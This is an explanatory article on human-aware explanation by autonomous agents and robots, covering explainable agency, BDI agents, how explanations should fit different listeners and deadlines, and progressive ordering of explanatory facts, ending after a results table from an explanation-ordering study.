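# Human-aware explanation for autonomous agents: fitting explanations to people and situations

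## What does it mean for an autonomous agent to explain itself?

Human-aware explanation is a research programme in artificial intelligence (AI) on how robots and software agents can give people reasons for what they do, and how those reasons should vary with the person who hears them. In this field, an *autonomous agent* is a software system or robot that chooses its own actions over time to pursue goals, such as a robot that carries parcels, a character in a computer game or a program that books flights.

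Suppose a hospital delivery robot takes the long way to a ward. Parked beds blocked the short corridor on its last two runs, so its route planner raised the estimated travel time there, and the long way is now faster by its estimate. Three people ask why the robot went that way. The technician who maintains it wants to know whether a sensor has failed, so it helps her to hear about the two blocked runs and the new estimate. A visitor standing by the lifts only wants to know whether the robot is about to cross his path and whether it stops for people. The ward manager needs to know that deliveries will run about four minutes late until someone moves the beds. These answers are about the same turn, and all of them can be true.

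An *explanation* is an account of the reasons for an action, given to a listener. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, counts pictures on a screen and coloured lights as explanations, as well as sentences, if the agent produces them to add to someone's knowledge of the agent. The *listener* is whoever receives the explanation, usually a person and sometimes another agent (many papers write "explainee"). Listeners have a *mental model*, a picture of what the agent knows, wants and can do, which may be inaccurate. For example, a visitor may wrongly assume that a robot can see him.

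An agent is *human-aware* if it takes account of a person's beliefs, preferences and situation when it acts or explains. The idea comes from human teamwork. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) observes that two people who share a task each form a rough model of the other's goals and capabilities, and rely on it. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) sets a similar and fairly demanding standard for machines. Besides its own model of the world, the agent needs an estimate of the person's goals and capabilities, and an estimate of what the person thinks the *agent's* goals and capabilities are. It needs the last estimate to tell which of its reasons the person doesn't already know.

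### Explaining a prediction and explaining behaviour

Much of the better-known work on explainable AI deals with single predictions, where a model takes an input, such as a scan, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis. Explaining the output means finding which parts of the input mattered. Two common tools, LIME and SHAP, do this by scoring each input feature for its influence on the result. Anjomshoae and colleagues call this *data-driven* explainable AI. They contrast it with *goal-driven* explainable AI, or *explainable agency*, which aims to build robots and agents that can explain their behaviour to a lay user.

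An agent's behaviour, unlike a single prediction, is a sequence of steps. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), where s is the agent's internal state at a step, a is the action it takes and o is what it then observes. Success or failure is a property of the whole sequence. Scoring the pixels in the hospital robot's last camera frame would not explain why it turned, because the reason lies two runs earlier.

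The same researchers tested how well the older tools work for agents. On an ordinary classification task, LIME and SHAP ranked the input features stably, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement). On two benchmarks for language-model agents, the tools could still identify broad qualities that go with success, such as recovery from errors, but could not reliably locate what went wrong in a particular run. A second method did better. A language model read the full log of each run, without being told the outcome, and marked which rules of good conduct the agent had broken. Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and went with a 49% lower chance of success. These findings are correlations based on a language model's labels. They also concern diagnosis, which matters more to the technician than to the visitor.

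What a full account of behaviour would contain is a question that Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, tried to settle with a list of four abilities. The agent should be able to

- explain the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives, its reasons for passing them over and what it expected from each;
- report what it actually did, in more or less detail as required;
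- explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and on request what it would have done in other circumstances;
- put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

Their model example is a robot that carries out a military mission and then answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. They thought this was far harder than explaining a single recommendation, because the agent must remember the states it passed through, the options it weighed and its reasons for choosing. In 2017 they knew of no system that had all four abilities. They also noted that an agent could have all four and still explain badly, so they wanted evaluations to centre on human judgement and also to test, more objectively, whether people can predict the agent's behaviour after hearing its explanations.

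An explanation can fail at several points. Following earlier work, Anjomshoae and colleagues split the process into three phases. *Explanation generation* works out the reasons an agent could give for an action. *Explanation communication* determines which of those reasons to give, when, in what form and through what channel. *Explanation reception* is what the listener understands, believes and does afterwards. In the hospital example, the agent generates an explanation that includes the blocked runs, the new estimate and the expected delay. It communicates only the delay to the manager, and reception includes whether she then sends someone to move the beds.

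### The kinds of agent

How much there is to work with at the generation phase depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

A *planning agent* has a model of its world and, before it moves, searches for a sequence of actions that leads to its goal. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes the cycle as sense, model, plan, act. Because the search compares options, a program that records it can report which route it rejected and the path cost that ruled that route out. The hospital robot is a planning agent.

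A *BDI agent*'s program explicitly represents its beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (adopted plans). In the loop described in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), the agent updates its beliefs, uses them to generate desires, filters out those it cannot realistically achieve and adopts the rest as intentions, which determine its plans. The adopted set must be consistent, although desires may conflict. Working systems often simplify this process. For example, the robot in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) has a fixed set of tasks and adopts every desire as a goal at once.

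BDI is attractive for explanation because people already use its vocabulary to talk about each other. Sado and colleagues give the example of a boy who opened the window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was. A BDI program can log its beliefs and goals as it runs and pick from the log when someone asks for an explanation, though not every entry will help. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) uses desires, beliefs and *valuings*, which are preferences between options. Suppose an office agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. Its explanation could cite the goal of having coffee, the belief that the card was available and a preference for the kitchen over some other source. The goal and belief show why the action had a point and was possible, while the preference shows why the agent chose it over another that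 would also have worked.

An agent that learns by *reinforcement* tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its choices to earn more. Sado and colleagues class the "model-free" variety as reactive, meaning that it responds to the present situation one action at a time and keeps no model of the world. Such an agent may not represent the fact that the corridor is blocked. It may have only a learned tendency to turn left in situations like this one, so an additional method has to supply the reasons. Reward decomposition, for example, splits the reward into named parts, such as time saved and collisions avoided, so an explanation can show which part favoured the action. Many agents are hybrids, with a reactive lower layer and a planner above it.

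Agents built on *large language models* carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking form, and reading the results. They can also give fluent reasons when asked, but *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that these reasons need not reflect the computations that generated the output. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, therefore build explanations from the log of the run. Their method breaks the user's request into separate requirements. At each step, it checks whether the agent acted as if it had met a requirement and whether anything in the log supports that. If an agent buys a ticket as though it were refundable, but no page it opened gave the refund terms, the method reports the mismatch. Human and automated judges rated the resulting explanations as more faithful and more complete than those from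 a language model that was simply given the log and asked to explain it.

### Why people supply reasons of their own

Anjomshoae and colleagues point out that if an agent gives no reasons for its actions, users make up their own, which may have little to do with how the agent works.

Two ideas from psychology and philosophy help explain the habit. *Theory of mind* is the ability to understand other people's mental states, including beliefs that differ from one's own or from the facts. Taking the *intentional stance*, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, means treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett contrasts this with the design stance (the car slows when the driver presses the brake because engineers built it that way) and the physical stance, which bases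 predictions on the laws of physics. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) stress in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* that taking the intentional stance does not guarantee getting the mental states right. It also does not require the machine to have mental states.

People can take this stance even towards very simple things. *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* (2020) cites a 1944 experiment in which viewers attributed mental states to abstract shapes. Responses to robots are more mixed. Marchesi and colleagues showed 106 Italian speakers photo stories about a humanoid robot called iCub and asked them to place a slider between a mechanical explanation (0) and a mental one (100). The overall average was 40.73, which leans mechanical, but the averages for individual stories ranged from about 10 to 78. Answers from participants new to robots also clustered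 towards the two ends, so people seem to settle on one vocabulary or the other depending on the scene. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 studies and found that people attribute mental states to robots more than to computers and less than to other humans. They also found that questionnaires and behavioural or brain measures sometimes give conflicting results, so it remains unclear how literally people mean these attributions.

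Whether the guess is right matters more for explanation, and it is often wrong. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) had people watch a small tracked robot whose overall function was to search a space for humans. Some saw only the robot, while others also saw a live display of which of its six drives (prioritised goals such as "detect human" or "protect motors") was active. The researchers scored answers about what the robot was doing and why from 0 to 6. The display raised the average from 1.86 to 3.39 in an online video study of 45 people, and from 1.89 to 3.52 among 55 visitors at a science centre. These are large gains given that nobody explained the display, but the averages were still little more than half marks. Even some viewers with science degrees badly misunderstood the robot after seeing the display, including one who thought it might be building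 a 3D map and preparing to throw something into a bucket.

People can also misjudge what a robot perceives. Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, used eye-tracking to find out which way people expected a robot to point when asked where a ball was, after someone had moved the ball behind a curtain. Participants mostly assumed that the robot had human-like senses. With an opaque curtain, 11 of the 13 who looked ahead to one of the robot's arms expected it to have missed the move. When the containers made a noise, all eight who looked ahead expected it to have heard. The numbers are small because only people who looked ahead counted. In follow-ups where the robot's vision differed from a human's, correct predictions rose from 26% on the first trial to 64% on the second, and stayed around 70% after that, simply because people watched what it did. Telling people in advance what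 the robot could perceive helped less. With the information, 63% of predictions were correct, compared with 44% without it, a difference that could be chance, although the information did clearly help when the robot could see through an opaque curtain.

Wrong guesses can also make people refuse something beneficial. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports that people turn down free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. The paper calls the imagined drawbacks "phantom costs" and connects them to missing information, which an explanation might supply.

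### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Until recently, most people rarely or never encountered autonomous agents. In September 2026, OpenAI launched personal agents called dots, which can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, describes a tester whose agent prepared an invoice and sent it after approval. On 2 December, OpenAI opened the service to ordinary paying subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes agents that pay at online checkouts with the user's approval. It also gives the example of an agent that detects that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

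Someone who has to approve a purchase or an invoice needs to know why the agent proposes it, and may have only a moment to decide. Thellman and Ziemke's participants corrected their mistaken assumptions by watching the robot act. But a personal agent does most of its work out of sight, so a user's wrong guess about why it chose one shop over another could go uncorrected for a long time.

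## Why is there no single best explanation for everyone?

The technician, the visitor and the ward manager all asked about the same turn by the hospital robot, and each needed a different true answer. The general argument goes like this:

1. Explaining is a three-place relation: someone explains something to someone.
2. An explanation succeeds if it fills the gap between what the listener knows and what the listener wants to understand.
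3. Listeners differ in their goals, their knowledge and their vocabulary, so they have different gaps.
4. The same true statement can therefore succeed with one listener and fail with another.
5. So no single explanation of an action is best for every listener.

The conclusion also requires that the gaps differ enough that one well-chosen statement can't fill nearly all of them. How much they differ is an empirical question, and it leaves the most room for disagreement.

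### Explaining as conversation

The three-place wording comes from the psychologist Denis Hilton. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, uses it to open its account of how people communicate explanations.

An agent that answers a question is explaining something to a listener, and it can do this badly, just as a plumber can when explaining a burst pipe to a tenant. Some philosophers leave the listener out and treat explanation as a relation between facts, so that frost explains the burst pipe whether or not anybody mentions it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes that philosophers have been reluctant to take up findings from psychology, and it quotes a comparison with astronomers, who study atmospheric distortion only to see the stars more clearly. The five steps are compatible with treating explanation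 as a relation between facts, because they concern the act of explaining those facts to someone.

Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, splits causal explanation into two stages. The explainer first works out what most probably caused the event (*hypothesis generation*), then uses that diagnosis to answer someone's particular question (*explanation tuning*). The tuning should follow four maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation: say what is true, say as much as the listener needs, keep to what is relevant, and be clear. Whether an explanation satisfies the last three depends on the listener.

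Hilton's main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If someone who knows nothing about rockets hears that it exploded because it was launched in cold weather, she has heard something true. But she can't see why the cold matters unless she knows that rubber rings sealed the booster rockets and that cold makes rubber stiff. Someone who already knows about the cold learns more from hearing how badly the seals worked at low temperatures. Calling the seals "O-rings" helps only people who know the term. The right explanation also depends on the question, since a person asking about the shuttle's design should hear about the seals, and a person asking about the decision to launch should hear about the cold.

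Three of the main findings in Miller's survey of more than 250 publications help explain how tuning works. One is that explanations are *contrastive*, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without stating the alternative. Hilton shows how much the answer can depend on that alternative with the question "Why did the US drop the atom bomb on Japan?" If it means "rather than invade", the answer should address the lives that would have been lost in an invasion. If it means "when it didn't bomb North Korea in 1951", the answer is that the US had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945.

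Explanations are also *selected*, because an event has many causes and people expect to hear only one or two. And they are *social*, because explainers choose causes based on what they think the listener believes. Miller describes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police report about George, a youth charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. The researchers had told participants that the partner already knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants picked causes that they thought the partner hadn't heard of.

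Telling everybody everything takes time, and irrelevant detail weakens the relevant part. In experiments by Tetlock and Boettger, which Miller also reports, people predicted a student's grades from his weekly hours of study. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about the student, the predictions became less extreme, apparently because people assumed the facts were there for a reason. In a later study, the effect disappeared when people learned that the facts had been picked at random.

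The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave the idea a formal version, which Miller summarises. Let K be the set of situations that the listener considers possible. An explanation is a fact that would, if true, be an actual cause of the event, and that removes situations from K until only one cause is left. The hospital technician's K might contain a failed sensor, a wrong map and a blocked corridor. "Beds blocked the corridor" removes the first two. The porter who parked the beds there has a K that contains only the blocked corridor, so the same sentence removes nothing. Halpern and Pearl also compare the explanatory power of partial explanations. C₁ has more explanatory power than C₂ for an event E if telling the listener C₁ raises the probability of E more than telling the listener C₂ would.

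### Why a generally good explanation fails some people

Cognitive science does offer some general standards. People tend to like explanations that make the event probable and that assume few causes. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, accept these standards but argue that an explanation which meets them can still fail individuals, for three reasons:

- People have different *decision-making spaces*, meaning the states, actions and costs they take into account. To most adults it is obvious that a locked front door needs a key. A toddler whose parents have always opened the door may not know this, and needs to hear about putting the key in the keyhole, turning it and pulling.
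- People plan differently, so they expect different sequences of steps even before they hear an explanation. If one person expects a robot to take the shortest route and another expects it to take the emptiest, different turns will surprise them.
- People differ in how, and how accurately, they revise their own picture afterwards. Told that a corridor was blocked, one listener may conclude that the robot will avoid it today and another that it always will.

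The running example is a household robot that goes to the pantry after its user asks for a cold fizzy drink. A user who thinks there is one in the fridge needs to hear that her younger brother drank it that morning. If she knows the fridge is empty, she may instead wonder how a drink from the pantry could be cold, and the useful answer is that the robot will add ice.

Sakai and Nagai derive these reasons by analysing what a planner needs, without running an experiment. The point about revising beliefs goes further than the five steps, because it means two people with the same gap can hear the same sentence and end up believing different things.

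### Three meanings of "subjective"

It is tempting to sum all this up by saying that the quality of an explanation is subjective, but that could mean any of the following:

- *Liking differs.* People prefer different explanations.
- *Usefulness differs.* Different explanations help different people to understand the agent, predict it or decide what to do.
- *Truth differs.* What counts as the agent's real reason depends on who is asking.

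The argument supports the claims about liking and usefulness but can't support the claim about truth, because it considers a single true statement that helps the technician but not the porter.

In Hilton's experiments, people made the same distinction between whether an explanation is true and whether it is relevant. Participants considered a watch that broke when a hammer hit it, and the hammer blow seemed a good explanation. When they learned that the blow was part of a routine factory test, they rated this explanation as less informative, less relevant and less good, but believed just as firmly that it was true. In that context, a fault in the glass becomes the better answer. Another case involved a factory worker who blamed his workplace for his lung cancer. When participants learned that he smoked heavily and that the disease ran in his family, they found his explanation both less relevant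 and less likely to be true. New context can make a true explanation useless or give grounds for thinking it false, and the two cases call for different responses. If an engineer leaves the seals out of an answer about the Challenger launch because the question was about that particular day, the engineer should still redesign them.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that the quality of an explanation also depends on the system it explains. An explanation is *faithful* if it states the factors that produced the system's decision. Suppose a system has a faithful explanation that convinces users, and the system is then replaced by one that decides differently while the explanation stays the same. Users find the explanation as convincing as before, but it is no longer faithful. Since the users haven't changed, faithfulness must depend on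 the system. Schuff and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people preferred one decision aid but performed better with another, so the aid people like best is not always the most useful.

### How much do people vary?

Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, had 17 people direct a simulated self-driving car through an unfamiliar city. At each junction the car suggested a direction and gave a reason in one of three forms: a sentence, a decision tree, or a *saliency map*, which highlights the objects in view that supposedly mattered to the suggestion. After the first task, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Participants knew that a wrong suggestion would come with an irrelevant reason, such as the time of day or the radio station, so those who read carefully could catch the error.

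On average, participants ranked sentences first, saliency maps second and trees last, with statistically significant differences between all three. Yet 20% ranked trees above saliency maps. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with saliency maps, but more than a quarter did at least as well with another form as with sentences. Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that personalisation is crucial.

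That is a lot to conclude from 17 people, since 20% of them is only three or four. The rankings are fairly reliable because each person's score adds up answers to five questions. The performance result is less reliable because each person did only nine main tasks, divided among three forms. With so few tasks, some people would do best with an unusual form by luck, even if everyone were alike.

A second experiment, by Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021) in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, varied how much the agent explained. The simulated agent had to fetch a key, pass through a door and reach a goal. Their method identifies steps that are hard to avoid. It simulates a few random moves from each state on the best route, then lets the agent head for the goal again. A state's importance is the share of trials in which the agent has to come back through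 it. Peaks in importance mark the *subgoals*, which here were the three parts of the task. The *key points* for a listener are the subgoals that would be missing from the listener's own idea of the route.

Sixty people watched a video of the agent's moves so far and read what it would do next. They then saw either all the key points or only the first one, and rated the explanation. The method scored above 4 out of 5 for making the reason clear, and the two versions differed significantly only in how succinct people found them. Overall ratings varied more for the short version (variance 1.45 against 0.93). Sakai and colleagues infer that some people were content to learn from the short version that the agent needed the key, while others wanted to know what came after. They report no test of the difference in variance, which would be of borderline significance by a simple variance test.

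In an earlier experiment with the same agent, people seemed to value brevity in an explanation only once they had understood it, which is one reason the right length might vary. Among people who said they could predict the agent's route, those who found the explanation succinct gave it an overall rating of 4.07, compared with 3.23 from the rest. Among people who couldn't predict the route, succinctness made no significant difference to the rating.

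The best explanation depends on the situation as well as the person. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports a study in which 104 people compared full and contrastive explanations in six scenarios involving a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. A contrastive explanation keeps only the reasons that separate the action from some alternative. People preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others. There was no significant overall preference in the remaining two, but in one of them the answers split into two opposing groups, which an average would not show.

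Listeners' attitudes also affect how well an explanation works. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) cites research in which explanations repaired trust better among people who already felt positively about robots.

### Is one good default enough?

People may still have enough in common for one default explanation to work well. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) provides some support for this. Participants imagined that SAM, a phone assistant, had unexpectedly bought them a bus ticket home. They then rated and ranked five explanations built from beliefs (no bicycle was available), desires (to let the user catch the bus), valuings (the bus is quicker than walking) and links (buying the ticket makes the bus ride possible).

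The favourite explanation combined beliefs with a valuing. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for desires. Links reduced the odds by 69%, but only the longest explanation had any, so its length may be the reason. Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that explanations with a single element, which several earlier systems gave, are too short. This seems right for the explanation that cited only beliefs, which ranked near the bottom, but the one that cited only a valuing did about as well as the one with all four elements. These tendencies were strong and shared across people.

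The best evidence for the objection comes from *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 149 people 20 minutes to check the work of a program that flags abusive comments, with the words that most influenced its decisions highlighted. They then tested whether age, gender, experience with AI or any of five personality traits predicted how much people engaged with the explanations, understood them and trusted the program. Hardly any of these characteristics predicted any of the outcomes. Older people and people more open to new ideas scored lower on actual understanding, but the effects were small. Scores fell by about half a point out of 15 for every ten years of age. Personality and age together accounted for about 11% of the variation. The researchers suggest that lay users may be much more alike than different, and question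 whether fine-grained personalisation is worth pursuing.

A standard explanation is also easier to audit. An inspector can check one template against the agent's program, compare the answers that different users received and notice if something is missing. If every user hears something different, the inspector has far more to check. The agent's owner could even withhold an awkward reason only from the users who would object to it.

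One limitation of Nimmo and colleagues' study is that it held constant most of the factors that should matter if explanations need to fit people and situations. Participants all had the same job at the same imaginary company, and nearly all rated their experience with AI between 1 and 4 on a ten-point scale, so their goals and background knowledge barely varied. They also all saw the same kind of explanation, highlighted words, so the study could show who understood it better but not whether those who struggled would have done better with another kind. The results do count against the narrower idea of tailoring explanations by personality or gender.

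Explanations that share a common *form* can still differ in content to suit the user. SAM's favoured explanation appealed to speed because SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user. Speed would be a poor reason to give someone who walks home for the exercise, and citing it might reveal a poor decision. Schuff and colleagues call explanation quality *intersubjective*, meaning that an explanation affects similar people similarly, so researchers can measure its quality objectively within a group, such as developers, domain experts or lay users. Each group could then have its own default, a compromise between one for everybody and one for each person.

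To make its explanations easier to audit, an agent can keep one full record of its reasons and draw each listener's explanation from it. The inspector then checks the record against the program and the explanations against the record. This would catch invented reasons, but it is less effective at catching misleading omissions, because every tailored explanation leaves something out and somebody has to judge whether the omission matters.

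An agent that knows nothing about its listener still needs a default, and a standard explanation can satisfy most people. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that explains a nurse's shift by identifying which rule a different shift would have broken. Eight of 12 people said one such explanation gave the right amount of information, while three wanted more and one wanted less.

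A wrong guess about the listener can also make an explanation less useful. In one of the pancake scenarios, the contrastive explanation gave the reason the robot hadn't flipped the pancake by tossing it. Probably few people had expected it to, and the explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip. None of these studies tested whether explanations fitted to each listener work better than a well-chosen default given to everyone, which advocates of tailoring would need to show.

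## Why plan the content and the delivery of an explanation together?

Fitting an explanation to a listener involves choosing what to tell her, when, in what order and through what channel. Systems usually make these choices in sequence, with one program working out the reasons for an action and another displaying or speaking whatever it receives. This works for a technician who reads a report at the end of a shift, but it can fail when the listener has little time.

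Suppose a nurse is pushing a wheelchair behind the hospital robot, four seconds from the junction where the robot will turn off to take the long way. She doesn't know that beds are blocking the short corridor. The first program produces a complete and correct reason: "The long way is now faster by my estimate, because on my last two runs beds blocked the short corridor." *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) gives 150 words a minute as a comfortable pace for listeners. At that pace, the sentence takes eight seconds. The nurse reaches the junction after hearing ten words, none of which mention the beds, and pushes the wheelchair into the blocked corridor. The robot could have said "Beds are blocking the short corridor" in less than two and a half seconds.

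The second program can't fix this by itself. Speaking faster makes the sentence harder to follow, and stopping early drops the part she needs. Picking out the useful words is a decision about content, because the program would have to identify which reason matters for her choice of route.

A short sentence can also come too late. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues' system takes roughly 10 to 20 seconds to compose an explanation. They consider this acceptable for explanations given after the event, but a robot that started composing near the junction would finish after the nurse had turned. It would have to prepare the warning earlier or do less computation.

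Let V(c, d) be the value to the listener of content c delivered in manner d, where d covers timing, order and channel. The usual design picks the best c as if the listener had unlimited time to take it in, then picks the best d for that c. Joint design picks the pair with the highest V. The two designs produce the same result if the same content is best however the agent delivers it, which is nearly true of written reports. They produce different results when a deadline or a narrow channel, such as a single lamp, makes some content useless. Joint design is harder because the agent needs an estimate of V and has many more combinations to compare.

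Robots face such limits more often than most software. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) notes that research on personalised explanations has mostly dealt with systems without bodies, and that a robot's physical actions give it more to explain. Those actions can also set the deadline for an explanation, as the robot's turn does for the nurse.

### Two reviews, five years apart

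Choosing content and delivery together requires information about the listener, which few systems had when Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019. They collected 303 papers and kept 62, all from the decade to 2018, in which an agent or robot explicitly communicated its reasons. Of these, 43% adapted explanations to the context alone, 10% to the user alone, 6% to both and 41% to neither, so only about ten of the 62 took the listener into account.

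Text made up 47% of the forms of presentation and speech only 3%. Yet about half of the application scenarios involved robots that shared a task with people or moved through a space, where a person's eyes and hands may be busy. 32% of the papers had no evaluation, and 39 of the 62 drew on no theory from psychology or social science. Researchers seem to have known that communication needed more work, because it was the topic they most often named for future research.

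Anjomshoae and colleagues then refined the three phases of explanation into nine steps. In the nurse's case, the steps would be:

1. The agent produces its behaviour (the robot turns left).
2. It identifies elements that could go into an explanation (the blocked runs and the time estimates).
3. It works out the rationale (the blocked runs raised one estimate, so the other route won).
4. It combines these into an explanation.
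5. It chooses a channel and a form (one spoken sentence).
6. The listener works out what the explanation means.
7. She compares it with what she expected.
8. She updates her picture of the agent's state of mind.
9. She uses what she has learned (and takes the long way too).

Generation covers the first four steps, communication the fifth and reception the rest. Reception loops back to generation because one message may not be enough. For this loop to work, the agent needs some measure of the listener's reaction and a model of her knowledge that it updates as she learns. The roadmap for researchers follows the same steps. Its goals include connecting explanation modules to the agent's actual decision-making, which most architectures of the time didn't support, and building agents that choose among several channels.

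This scheme still treats delivery as a single step after the explanation is complete. In a conversation, the loop makes up for that because a confused listener can ask again, but someone who gets a warning at a junction has no chance to do so. The nine steps also don't determine when to deliver the explanation.

Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera (2024) reviewed the field again in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots*, narrowing 803 search results to 22 papers, nearly all on working methods for robots. Half of the systems now explained in real time, and three combined several formats, an approach that Anjomshoae and colleagues had found almost absent. One used a large language model to interpret the robot's logs. It was still common for systems to produce only text (14 of the 22) and to be tested only in simulation (18).

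Half of the papers proposed no method for evaluating explanations, even though the reviewers' quality checklist for selecting papers gave credit for one. Only four papers both presented real-time explanations and proposed a way to evaluate them. That combination matters most for joint design, because a late explanation may look fine to someone who judges it without a deadline. The reviewers' data form had no field for adaptation to the user or the context, so nobody can tell from this review whether the low 2019 figures have risen.

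Researchers still study the generation of explanations separately. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) describes a recent move towards basing robots' explanations on causal models, which can cover actions that the robot could have taken but didn't.

Research on robots that learn from people has a similar split. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues found that researchers who work on explaining what a robot has learned seldom consider the physical interface, while interface designers seldom have robot learning in mind. They describe one method that avoids this split. A robot arm that is learning to assemble a chair asks its teacher to choose between two motions. In both, the robot picks up the chair leg, which it has learned to do, but it then carries the leg to a different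 place in each, which shows that it is unsure where the leg goes. The choice of question determines both what the teacher finds out about the robot and how she finds it out.

Habibian and colleagues conclude that developing learning and communication together can improve people's teaching and trust, and help the person and the robot adapt to each other. Their own experiment supports a weaker hypothesis, that telling teachers what the robot has learned improves the interaction. A robot that handles learning and communication in separate stages could also tell them this.

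### Progressive explanations

The order in which an agent presents facts is part of the delivery, but a good order depends on what the facts are. In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) built a method that plans both the facts and their order. In their opening example, Amy wants to go shopping, and her friend Monica tells her that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and only then that the shops are closed for a holiday, so they should go to the park. All of this is true, and the car and the weather matter for the park too. But hearing the first two facts first encourages Amy to go shopping, which the third rules out.

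The method treats the listener's mental model as a list of separate beliefs. An explanation is a series of single changes to that list, and it is complete once the agent's plan is the best available plan according to the corrected list. Among complete explanations, the method looks for the one that takes the least mental effort to follow, called a *progressive explanation*.

It treats the choice of what to say next as a *Markov decision process*. This is a standard description of a series of choices, made up of states, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. For explanations, the parts are:

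- *State:* the listener's current model, M.
- *Action:* telling her one fact, f.
- *Transition:* the probability P(M′ | M, f) that her model becomes M′ after she hears f.
- *Reward:* a score R(M, M′) for the step, which should reflect how easy it is to follow.
- *Goal:* a model in which the agent's plan makes sense.

There is also a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

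The reward is a weighted sum of features, R(M, M′) = θ₁ψ₁(M, M′) + … + θₖψₖ(M, M′). Some features (ψ) are specific to the task, such as where on a map a danger lies. Others measure how much hearing a fact changes the plan the listener expects. They compare the old and new plans by their actions, their cost and the number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

A hospital example shows why changes of plan might matter. Suppose a listener expects the robot to take the short corridor, or the lift if the corridor is blocked, or the long way if neither is usable. In fact, beds block the corridor and the lift is out of order. If she hears about the beds first, she has to change the plan she expects twice, first to the lift and then to the long way. If she hears about the lift first, she still expects the corridor, so she changes only once, to the long way, when she hears about the beds.

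To find the weights (θ), Zakershahrak and colleagues used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from people's choices to a reward that would make those choices likely. Write R(ζ) for the total reward of a series of facts ζ. The probability that someone chooses that series is then

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Σ exp(R(ζ′)),

where the sum runs over every possible series ζ′. People are therefore most likely to choose the best order but may choose others. The program adjusts the weights until the orders that people actually chose are as probable as possible, and then searches for the highest-scoring order in new situations.

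The choices came from online participants. In the first experiment, they played rescuers guiding a person out of an office building after an earthquake. Each scenario included a few of ten possible changes to the building, such as a fire in a doorway or a power cut, and the participants chose the order in which to explain them. The researchers learned the weights from 66 responses to five scenarios and tested them on 27 responses to three others. The method's order matched 23 of the 27.

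This is a good result, but it supports a well-chosen default order more than an order for each person. The method produces one order for each scenario, so it matched 23 responses only because most people chose the same order. A few facts can also be arranged in only a few ways, and the paper does not report how often a guess would match.

The second experiment used a maze-like map of a damaged nuclear plant, where up to seven marked places could be dangerous. Participants again chose the order for telling someone about the dangers, and the weights came from 21 usable responses. New participants then played the person inside the plant. They heard about the dangers in the learned order, in a random order or in order of distance from the start, and had four minutes to work out a safe route.

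| Order of the facts | Correct routes | Workload score (lower is easier) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 26 of 27 (96%) | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 (85%) | 52.5 |
| By distance | 8 of 12 (67%) | 58.4 |

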